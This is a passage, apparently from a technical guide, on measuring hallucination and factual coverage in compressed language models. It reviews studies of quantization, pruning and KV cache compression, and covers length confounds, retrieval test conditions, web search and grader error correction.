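Longer answers did not always cover much more. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, based on the published ratios of claims to reference facts. Gemini's coverage was only slightly higher, at 44.4% compared with 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower. But LongFact's reference lists averaged only 7.4 facts, so many of Gemini's extra claims may have been true and useful but not listed.

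Jafari and colleagues did not test compressed models. A team applying their method to a compressed model should build the list of facts from outside sources, not from the original model's answers. Otherwise the original would score 100% by definition, and the compressed model would be expected to repeat the original's mistakes as facts.

### Scoring rules that matter more than the model

Amatya and colleagues separately applied five training methods meant to make models more factual to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used VeriScore to grade answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general instructions. None of the methods made the model substantially more factual, and changes to the scoring rules affected the results more than the training did. The study did not cover compression, but a team using VeriScore on a compressed model would face the same scoring choices.

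#### Irrelevant claims and repetition

One trained model, asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him. It then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. Nearly all of these claims were true, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality during training, although it contained no facts about Suarez.

For every method except one that produced very short answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on the general instructions. These drops are probably too large, because two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

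VeriScore can also count the same fact more than once. It credited one biography twice for saying that its subject was a community leader. Such repetition raises the number of supported claims, and often precision, but not coverage, which counts each reference fact once.

#### Answers with no claims

A training method called FAITH cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Its answers to the general instructions usually contained no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero, which put FAITH's average at 10.1%. Leaving them out would have raised the average to 78.1%. Neither average shows how often the model's answers contain no claims, so the team should report that share separately.

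Even with those answers counted as zero, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37% against 35% for the untrained model. But it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, while the untrained model averaged 12. The F1@20 scores reflected this difference, at about 0.04 for FAITH and 0.37 for the untrained model.

Excluding refusals can have the same effect on short answers. Another method, KnowRL, raised a model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.92% to 4.56%, according to its developers. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and also found a rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But their percentages leave out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of all 500 questions.

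| SimpleQA, 500 questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, which may be useful, but it did not recall more facts. KnowRL's reward helps explain the refusals. It gives two points for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives one for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than the one point for refusing only if p is above two-thirds.

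#### Evidence and the target K

VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if it finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, although its answers were the same. Two of the training methods moved from below the untrained model to above it. Jafari and colleagues, who also used Wikipedia, found a precision of 8.0% for the same model on a different set of biographies. Claim precision from two studies is not comparable unless they used the same evidence. A team comparing compressed models can save the search results for each claim so that a later search doesn't change the label.

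Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. The methods kept the same order because all of them except FAITH wrote answers of similar length. The illustrative ranking does change with K, because Model A writes much less than the original.

VeriScore's claim extraction also varied. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, so a small difference between two models may come from the grader.

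### Claim-level tests of compressed models

Few studies have graded compressed models claim by claim. An early one, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), introduced HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions in five subject areas. GPT-4 extracted the factual claims from each answer and judged them from its own knowledge. Only claims it judged false counted as hallucinations, not those it was unsure about.

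Li and colleagues quantized two Llama 2 chat models and tested them on about 200 questions per subject. They calculated a micro rate (the share of false claims in each answer, averaged over all answers) and a macro rate (the share of answers with at least one false claim). The table gives the micro rates.

| Subject | 7B original | 7B 8-bit | 7B 4-bit | 13B original | 13B 8-bit | 13B 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
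| Biomedicine | 26.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 33.8% |
| Finance | 24.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.9% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Science | 14.1% | 13.8% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| Education | 27.7% | 26.8% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 27.7% |
| Open domain | 33.2% | 30.4% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 33.7% | 33.7% |

In Li and colleagues' results, quantization clearly raised the hallucination rate in biomedicine, by 5 to 7 points, at both 8 and 4 bits. In the other four subjects, the 4-bit rates changed by between −1.5 and +2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that 8-bit quantization usually has little effect and that 4-bit quantization significantly increases hallucination, but their figures support a narrower conclusion.

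Both rates also depend on length. Li and colleagues observe that some models hallucinated less because they wrote shorter answers with fewer facts, and that Claude 2 had a low rate on open-domain questions because it kept refusing them. The macro rate is especially sensitive to length. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains an error is 41% with five claims and 88% with 20. The results for the quantized models do not include the number of claims, so changes in length could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of quantization.

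In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) asked five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, for biographies of 100 people and graded the answers with VeriScore. Average scores hardly changed at 8 bits, rising 0.8 points with one method and falling 0.1 with another. At 4 bits they fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points, and only the largest of these drops, with BNB-nf4, was statistically significant.

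Mekala and colleagues gave answers with no checkable claims a score of zero, and found that these answers caused most of the decline. They made up 29% of the original Llama 3.1 70B's answers and 52% of the BNB-nf4 version's. If the biographies the model did write were as good after quantization as before, this change alone would lower its average score by about a third. The drop is a loss to someone who wants a biography, but it is not evidence that the quantized model makes more things up.

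Neither study tested pruning or KV cache compression, and Mekala and colleagues kept the answers under 650 tokens, so there is little direct evidence about how compression affects the factual accuracy of long answers. There is much more evidence about how it affects answer length, though most of it comes from mathematics and coding tests.

### How compression changes length

Compression can make answers shorter, as with the 70B Llama model above and the 7B coding model that named far fewer packages at 4 bits.

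Models that reason before answering often write more after compression. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantized the weights of several reasoning models and measured how the number of reasoning tokens changed. The table shows averages over six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning.

| Model and method | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in reasoning length |
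|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit AWQ | +0.7 | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit GPTQ | −5.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit AWQ | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit round-to-nearest | +0.8 | +43% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit GPTQ | −0.1 | +19% |

The round-to-nearest version of Qwen3-30B was about as accurate as the original but wrote 43% more reasoning. Testing accuracy alone would not have shown the extra reasoning. The 276% average increase depends heavily on one coding test, where reasoning grew more than tenfold. Without that test, the average would be 140%.

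Much of the extra reasoning was repetition. Lian and colleagues compared the steps in each chain of reasoning and found more near-duplicates after 3-bit quantization. They also found phrases such as "let me verify" that did not lead to better answers.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that compression can lengthen a model's reasoning and make it fail to give answers it had already reached. At 3 bits, a 1.5-billion-weight model's reasoning on a mathematics test grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, it had worked out the right answer but failed to give it. The original model did this 19 times. Similarly, a fact missing from a compressed model's answer might still appear in its reasoning.

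KV cache compression can lengthen or shorten answers. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) found that R-KV, set to keep a quarter of the cache, lengthened answers to mathematics problems by 39% in one model and 79% in another. In *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), one cache method lengthened answers from three models by 14–23%, while another, StreamingLLM, shortened them by 2–15%. Pruning can also lengthen reasoning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model used 799 tokens on simple arithmetic problems, compared with 386 for the original, and was slightly less accurate.

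Evaluators usually don't grade the reasoning, but it can still affect the score by using up the token limit. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports an extreme case from quantizing the running memory that some models keep of earlier text. At 4 bits, one model averaged about 63,400 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics test, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost nothing right. Amatya and colleagues had to exclude ten answers from one of their models because the text ended before the reasoning was finished.

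A truncated answer has fewer claims, so a scoring script could classify it as concise. The team should count truncated answers separately, as it does blank replies, and record separate lengths for the reasoning and the visible answer.

### Comparing answers of different lengths

Before correcting for answer length, the team needs to know whether compression has changed it. *AbridgeKV* (2026) compares the whole distribution of lengths, not just the average. For every length, it calculates the share of each model's answers that are no longer than that, then reports the largest difference between the two models' shares. A second run of the uncompressed model, with a different random seed, differed from the first by 0.017. The paper's own compression method differed by 0.024, which is within the range expected by chance. R-KV differed by 0.33, and 32% of its answers reached the token limit.

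#### A fixed claim budget

One remedy is to grade the same number of claims from each model. Suppose 11 of the first 12 claims in the original model's example biography are supported, and 19 of the other 28. Its precision on the first 12 is 92%, compared with 83% for Model A. The original model's overall precision was lower, at 75%, because it went on to include less certain details that Model A left out.

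This comparison favours models that put their safest facts first, and it ignores everything after the cut-off. Grading a random 12 of the original's 40 claims would not help, because on average 75% of them would be supported, as in the full answer. The team could instead ask every model for exactly 12 facts. That tests a different task, but it is a fair comparison if users will also ask for short lists.

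#### Equal length limits

The team can also give every model the same length limit, such as 150 words. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and answers, recommends ranking models under the limit they will have in use. It found that models differ widely in how well they handle shorter answers, and that neither their size nor their accuracy without a limit predicts this.

A limit does not make a terse model write more, so Model A's 12 claims might stay at 12. The limit should apply only to the visible answer, with enough separate room for reasoning. Otherwise, the quantized models that reason longest would have the least room left to answer.

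An instruction to write less can reduce accuracy. When Lian and colleagues told a 4-bit model not to restate things, its reasoning on a coding test became 30% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Lotfi and colleagues instead made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely, which shortened reasoning by 12–23% on average, while accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. If the team uses either method, it should apply the same method to the original model.

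#### Results by length band

Grouping answers by length can reveal differences that an overall average hides. In this illustration, each model answers 100 requests, and each row shows the average precision of its answers.

| Illustrative answers | Original: number | Original: precision | Model A: number | Model A: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 claims | 20 | 90% | 80 | 86% |
| More than 15 claims | 80 | 73% | 20 | 68% |
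| All answers | 100 | 76% | 100 | 82% |

Model A has higher precision overall but lower precision in both length bands. Its overall precision is higher only because most of its answers are short, and short answers have higher precision in both models.

The bands still do not compare the models on the same requests, because Model A may write a short answer about someone whom the original covers at length. The team can fix this by grouping the requests by the length of the original's answers and using the same groups for Model A. Each group then compares the models on the same subjects, although their answers may again differ in length.

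#### Counts of true and false claims

The simplest remedy is to report the number of supported and unsupported claims in each answer. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates alongside scores that exclude irrelevant claims. Counts don't require a limit or a choice of K, and they show what a reader gains and loses from a shorter answer.

In the Curie biographies, Model A makes 8 fewer unsupported claims and 20 fewer supported claims than the original. If all supported claims are equally useful, Model A's answer is better only if each unsupported claim does more harm than 2.5 supported claims do good. That might be true of medical advice but not of a first draft that an editor will check. The calculation should leave out repeated and irrelevant claims, because counting them would make the longer answer look more useful than it is.

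## Separating stored knowledge from supplied documents

Many systems supplement a model's memory with retrieval, in which a search tool finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval can hide lost knowledge. If Model A no longer recalls that Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1911, it can still copy the year from an encyclopedia page. A test that supplies the page would not reveal the loss, but the model would still be unable to recall the year if the search failed.

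Retrieval can also cause errors that look like fabrication. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article on tests of web-searching models in February 2026, lists three ways an answer can go wrong: the question contains a false detail, the retrieved document lacks the needed fact, or the model fails to extract it. All three can produce the same wrong answer, though only the third is a reading failure.

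### The same questions under four conditions

To tell these causes apart, the team can ask each question four times: with no document, with the right document, with an irrelevant document, and with the right document after removing the answer. For the Curie question, the irrelevant document might be an article about the Panama Canal. Deleting "1911" from Curie's biography does not remove the answer if another sentence says that she won the prize eight years after her first one in 1903.

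The three documents should be about the same length as each other and as the documents users will supply, because the damage from KV cache compression depends on length. When the lengths match, each comparison between conditions isolates a different ability.

| Comparison | What changes | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No document and right document | The answer becomes available | How far a document makes up for missing knowledge |
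| No document and irrelevant document | The prompt gains useless text | Distraction by extra text |
| Irrelevant document and answer removed | The text is now about the right subject | Whether related text leads the model to invent an answer |
| Answer removed and right document | The text now contains the answer | Whether the model finds and uses the evidence |

Every condition should use the same instruction, such as "Use the document if it helps, and say so if you don't know," so that a correct answer from memory is acceptable in all of them. If the application requires answers from the document only, the team should repeat the three document conditions with that rule. In the last two, the model should then respond that the document does not say, and even "1911" counts as unfaithful.

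In the illustrative example, the team asks 200 questions under each condition. It sets Model C's system to keep the question in the cache, so that losing the question doesn't affect the test of how well the model uses documents. Each cell gives the number of right answers, then wrong answers. The remaining questions went unanswered.

| Illustrative model | No document | Right document | Irrelevant document | Answer removed |
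|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 50 | 190 / 6 | 96 / 50 | 98 / 56 |
| Model A (weights rounded to 4 bits) | 60 / 56 | 184 / 8 | 56 / 54 | 58 / 60 |
| Model B (some layers removed) | 92 / 66 | 150 / 40 | 80 / 76 | 84 / 96 |
| Model C (part of the KV cache discarded) | 100 / 50 | 120 / 60 | 96 / 52 | 96 / 58 |

Model A gives 40 fewer correct answers than the original model when neither has a document, but only six fewer when both have the right one. Its problem is lost or inaccessible knowledge, and retrieval makes up for most of it. Model B gives 40 wrong answers even with the right document, so it also uses documents poorly. It fabricates more answers when the text is on the right subject but lacks the fact (96) than when the text is irrelevant (76). Model C matches the original without a document but falls far behind with one, which suggests that evidence was lost from the cache.

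Some right answers in the second column come from memory. To measure reading alone, the team can look only at the questions that each model failed without a document. Suppose that, when given the right document, the original correctly answers 92 of the 100 questions it had failed, Model A 126 of 140, Model B 66 of 108 and Model C 40 of 100. Model A then reads almost as well as the original, at 90% against 92%, while Models B and C score 61% and 40%.

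The results also allow a rough forecast of accuracy in use. If the search finds the right document for a share h of questions and an irrelevant one for the rest, then:

expected accuracy = h × accuracy with the right document + (1 − h) × accuracy with an irrelevant document

With a search that succeeds 90% of the time, the original would get about 90% right and Model A about 86%. If the search succeeded only half the time, the figures would be about 72% and 60%. Whether a compressed model is an acceptable substitute can therefore depend on the search tool used with it.

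These comparisons work only if every model receives the same documents in the same order, cut off at the same point. If each model writes its own search queries, a compressed model may retrieve worse pages, and a wrong answer could come from a bad query or from misreading the pages. Saving one set of documents and reusing it for every model avoids this problem.

### Summaries from pruned models

Summarization tests resemble the right-document condition because the model always receives the source text. They measure faithfulness to that text, and the hallucination benchmark *HALoGEN* (2025) does the same for summaries.

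An early study of compression found that pruned models did better on such tests. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights from five models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. The models summarized news articles, legal terms and reports of clinical trials, and three automatic metrics scored the summaries. Two were versions of SummaC, which uses a separate model to estimate whether the document supports each sentence. The third, HaRiM+, compares how probable the summary's words are with and without the document.

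The pruned models had significantly lower hallucination risk in 284 of 300 comparisons, and risk fell steadily as pruning increased. For Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda, one ratio of the original model's score to the pruned model's was 0.98 with 10% of the weights removed, 0.90 with 30% and 0.73 with 50%. Higher SummaC scores mean more consistent summaries, so a ratio of 0.5 means the pruned model scored twice as high as the original. It does not mean the pruned model made half as many unsupported statements, because these ratios do not count errors.

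Chrysostomou and colleagues also had the original and pruned versions of two models summarize 100 news articles, then asked people to compare the summaries. The table shows how often people chose each version for each question.

| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B original | Llama-2 7B pruned | Mistral 7B original | Mistral 7B pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
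| Leaves out more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Matches the document's meaning better? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

For Llama, the human judgments support the automatic result. But pruning also led to more omissions and repetition, and the original model's summaries more often matched the article's meaning. For Mistral, the difference in hallucinations was only two articles in 100.

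The researchers suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces the model to rely on the document. They found that heavily pruned models reused more of the source's wording, and that greater overlap correlated with lower hallucination risk, as strongly as −0.97 for Mistral. But both quantities change as pruning increases, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other, which weakens this evidence. In the Llama-2 models, overlap with the source fell until about 30% of the weights were gone, while hallucination risk was already falling, so copying cannot explain that part of the decline.

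A more direct test would use documents with altered facts, such as a biography that misprints Curie's prize year as 1912. If pruning makes a model rely more on the document, the pruned model should answer "1912" more often than the unpruned one.

Even if the copying explanation is right, a lower score does not mean a better summary. A model that repeated the first two sentences of every article would make no unsupported claims, but it would miss anything important further down. The score also doesn't measure factual recall. The proposed explanation assumes that pruning damaged the model's stored knowledge, so a team that took the lower score as a sign of general reliability would be wrong.

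Later work found both the same misleading improvement and the opposite trend. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) covers models built from many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. When extreme pruning removed many whole experts, one of the study's two hallucination measures fell because the summaries left out critical information and made fewer assertions.

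On general news, however, hallucination rose with pruning. The rate for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, went from 1.3% to 11.1% at 37.5% pruning. Two standard measures of summary quality, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, stayed within 2% of the unpruned model's scores up to 62.5% pruning. In-domain results on biomedical text were also largely stable up to 50–62.5%, so a team that tested only on biomedical text would have missed the rise on news.

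The two studies used different models, pruning methods and measures of hallucination, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the trend. The 2023 result should be read as applying only to the five models tested. Evaluations of a pruned model's summaries need to report claim counts and coverage, as they do for other long answers.

### Quantized models and long inputs

Summarizing short articles is a weak test of a model's ability to find a detail. Mekala and colleagues, whose biography results appeared above, also tested their quantized models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In RULER, the model has to find items hidden in a long English text. ONERULER uses the same task in 26 languages. In NoCha, the model judges pairs of true and false claims about whole books. In another test, the models had to write short stories that satisfied a list of constraints.

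| Task | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding details in long text (RULER, ONERULER) | No significant change | Drops of up to 16 points |
| Judging claims about books (NoCha) | No significant change | Smaller drops |

| Writing stories under constraints | −0.3 to −1.8 points | −1.0 to +0.8 points |

These are averages over five models. The small drops on NoCha are not reassuring, because the original models had little accuracy to lose. They got only about 30% of the pairs right, and guessing would give 25%.

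The quantization method mattered as much as the number of bits. Both 8-bit methods lowered the average score across all tasks by less than 1 point. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lowered it by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and BNB-nf4 by 6.9. BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit method in some widely used software, so a team could use it without having chosen it.

Losses also grew with the length of the input. With the worst method, the average loss was up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that rounding errors build up in the part of the computation that tracks each token's position. A 4-bit model that passes a test with one-page documents may still fail on a long contract.

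Two models of similar size could react very differently to the same compression method. On ONERULER, BNB-nf4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. A good result on one task also did not guarantee a good result on another. 8-bit GPTQ lowered the same Llama model's score by 11.1 points on NoCha but caused no similar drop on the two retrieval tests. In English, the 4-bit methods lowered ONERULER accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points, but BNB-nf4 lowered it by 14 points in other widely used languages, so a team serving users in several languages cannot rely on an English test.

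ONERULER includes some texts with no hidden item, where the correct response is to say there is none, similar to the answer-removed condition. An average over texts with and without a hidden item doesn't show whether a model missed items that were there or invented ones that weren't, so the team should score the right-document and answer-removed conditions separately.

### When the cache loses the evidence

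By discarding the entries for one crucial phrase, KV cache compression can turn the right-document condition into the answer-removed condition without anyone noticing.

In an example from *Compression-Aware Abstention*, a model must name the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The supplied text gives the answer as Mike Medavoy. Compressing the text removes his name but leaves the rest, which still reads as relevant, and the model answers "Kevin Smith."

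The study used questions that require two facts from a text. For each question, it located the few words that state each fact and checked how many of their tokens survived compression. The evidence counted as present if at least 80% of the tokens for both facts remained, and as removed if less than 30% remained for either. The study left out cases in between. This produced 97 test cases with the evidence and 366 without it.

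On the 366 cases without evidence, Qwen2.5-7B gave 232 confident wrong answers. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on about 2,600 examples, teaching the model to answer when the evidence remained and decline when it did not. Confident wrong answers fell to seven. When the evidence was present, the trained model answered correctly at least as often as the original, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

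Simply instructing the model to decline when the context lacked the answer worked less well than training it on several compression methods. The instructed model refused about half of the answerable questions, even when 80% of the text remained. The trained versions refused 6–10%.

These results come from an easier task than real cache compression. The researchers deleted the discarded tokens from the text and gave the model the rest as an ordinary prompt. When they compressed the cache itself, the untrained model answered only four of the 97 questions whose evidence had survived, and the best trained version answered 24. Keeping the cache entries for the right words therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use them, so a team has to test Model C by running the compressed cache rather than by deleting words from a document.

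A rule that ignores the text can also do well on the study's combined score, which counts right answers when the evidence is present and refusals when it is not. Refusing whenever less than 80% of the text remained would score 93%, while the trained models scored 84–86%. The rule works because heavy compression nearly always removes the evidence and light compression seldom does. When half the text remained, the evidence was present almost as often as it was absent, and the rule scored 54% against 65–69% for the trained models.

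Compressing the cache can also weaken the instructions it holds. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* that some instructions in a prompt lose their effect much sooner than others as compression increases. They did not test an instruction to answer only from the document, so the team should check that it still works at the compression level they plan to use.

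### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

Compressing the cache can also damage a model's explanation while leaving its answer intact. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026), an uncompressed model wrote out its reasoning on a problem. The researchers then compressed the cache for that reasoning, usually to 256 tokens, and had the model write its final response. A language model graded both the answer and the reasoning shown with it. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on questions about long documents from RULER.

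| Cache | AIME accuracy | Right AIME answers with faulty reasoning | RULER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 78.9% |
| KIVI (2-bit quantization) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 64.3% |
| SnapKV (keeps entries with high attention) | 50.0% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| StreamingLLM (keeps the first and latest entries) | 20.0% | 23.5% | 32.7% |

With SnapKV, the model still answered half of the AIME problems correctly, but its reasoning was not fully correct for about two-thirds of those answers. Typically, it stated the answer first and then constructed a justification for it. In a stricter comparison, Ai and colleagues kept only the problems that the model had also answered correctly, with sound reasoning, when using the full cache. The reasoning was no longer sound in 64.8% of these with SnapKV and 4.2% with KIVI.

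Accuracy itself fell on the RULER questions, because a model can't work out a fact from a document once the relevant text is gone. Accuracy is therefore a better sign of cache damage on document questions than on mathematics.

Quantizing the cache generally worked better than discarding parts of it, though not on every task. KIVI, a quantization method, lost nearly 15 points on RULER. On a set of difficult science questions, it raised the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 42.3% to 55.5%.

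The replay method also differs from normal use, where the model writes its reasoning with the compressed cache from the start. Ai and colleagues tested normal use on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME and say that the pattern persists, but their results give little support for this. SnapKV's accuracy was 26.7%, against 56.7% for the full cache, and none of its eight right answers had faulty reasoning. Eight answers are too few to settle the matter. With such heavy compression, wrong answers may be a larger danger in normal use than right answers with faulty reasoning.

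If users rely on the explanation, as they might in medicine or law, the team should grade it separately from the answer and check each step against the document.

### Mixed accuracy with compressed caches

Less extreme compression gives less consistent results. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compared cache methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. SnapKV discarded three-quarters of the cache, while CaM merges entries instead of simply dropping them. The tests included HotpotQA, which asks questions whose answers draw on several documents, and Multi-News, which asks for summaries. Both are scored by how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

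| Cache | Llama, HotpotQA | Llama, Multi-News | Mistral, HotpotQA | Mistral, Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.7 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 26.4 |
| KIVI (4-bit) | 56.0 | 27.0 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| SnapKV | 59.2 | 23.0 | 48.4 | 24.3 |
| CaM | 59.8 | 17.6 | 48.6 | 16.7 |

On Llama, SnapKV and CaM improved question answering but harmed summaries. Agrawal and Mayer explain that a question usually depends on a few important passages, which these methods tend to keep, while a summary needs the whole text. But on Mistral, the same methods lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test.

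The gains on Llama may not come from compression. CaM compresses the cache only after every 32 tokens of the answer, so it rarely runs when answers are short. On two other sets of document questions, it left the cache almost at full size. If the same happened on HotpotQA, compression can't explain a gain of four points. Some of the difference could come from software, because the full-cache baseline ran on KIVI's code while SnapKV and CaM ran on a different library. The team should therefore run its original model in the same software as each compressed version and record how much the cache shrank.

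Neither score measures hallucination. A summary can overlap less with the reference because it omits facts, invents them or words them differently. The results help a team choose which tasks to test, but the team would still have to grade the claims to measure hallucination.

### Web search

A model with web search has to find its own documents, so a test covers searching and reading together. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated grader looked up and read each source.

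*HalluHard* counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source is wrong, does not exist or does not support the claim. Its hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail this test, except in coding, where it is the share of replies with at least one invented package, import or function call. AA-Omniscience defines hallucination differently, so these figures are not comparable with the rates given earlier. The table shows the two models that were tested both with and without search. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

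| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and lowered it by about 16 points for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus did slightly worse on coding.

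Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The 60% for Opus without search is therefore not the share of its claims that were false, and part of the improvement with search comes from better citations.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measure wrong or invented references separately from claims that the cited source does not support. With search, wrong or invented references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims remained common partly because many papers were available only as PDF files, which the models could not open.

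The models also used different sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims were better supported. The results therefore compare how well the complete systems worked, not how accurately each model uses the documents it is given.

In a conversation, a model also works from its own earlier replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates outside coding rose with each turn. If compression adds errors to the first reply, later replies could repeat them, so single-question tests may understate the harm.

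Fan and colleagues did not test compressed models. A team that plans to deploy one with web search can test it and the original model twice. In the first run, both models get the same saved pages, so the test compares only how well they use what they read. In the second, each model does its own searching. If the compressed model scores as well as the original in the first run but worse in the second, the problem is probably in its search queries or its choice of pages.

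## Checking the grader and the margin of error

The counts so far rely on every grade being correct, and they come from a limited set of questions. Chance, or a grader that makes more mistakes on one model than on another, can create or hide a difference between the models. The team can estimate how often the grader is wrong by labelling some answers by hand, and can calculate the margin of error from the question-by-question results.

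### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers and labels 20% of them wrong. It will have missed some wrong answers and mislabelled some right answers or refusals as wrong. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong answers that the grader labels wrong. Specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly does not label wrong. Together they determine the rate the team sees:

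observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the observed 20%, with a sensitivity of 0.90. The figures are illustrative, and the counts are rounded.

| Specificity | Labelled wrong | Of these, truly wrong | Of these, mislabelled | Wrong answers missed | True rate |
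|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 159 | 41 | 18 | 17.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 112 | 88 | 13 | 12.5% |

Two models with the same score can therefore have true error rates five points apart if the grader's specificity differs between them. This could happen if a compressed model hedges more or garbles its formatting, and the grader marks some of its right answers wrong because of it. Models with the same true error rate can also get different scores. If both were wrong 17.6% of the time, the one graded with a specificity of 0.90 would score 24%.

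Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from research on medical screening tests. They apply it to the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is the chance that the grader recognizes a correct answer. A team that copies figures from another study should check which kind of answer each figure describes.

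### Word overlap and answer length

Some evaluators grade by word overlap instead. A common rule labels an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. A long correct answer can fail because most of its words are not in the reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this word-overlap rule and a language-model grader, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers the rule flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Both caught about 96% of the wrong answers. These figures show that the rule's main fault is false alarms, although the paper says at one point that it misses many hallucinations. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

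The choice of labels also changed how well hallucination detectors seemed to work. A detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong, using signals such as perplexity or semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, so guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

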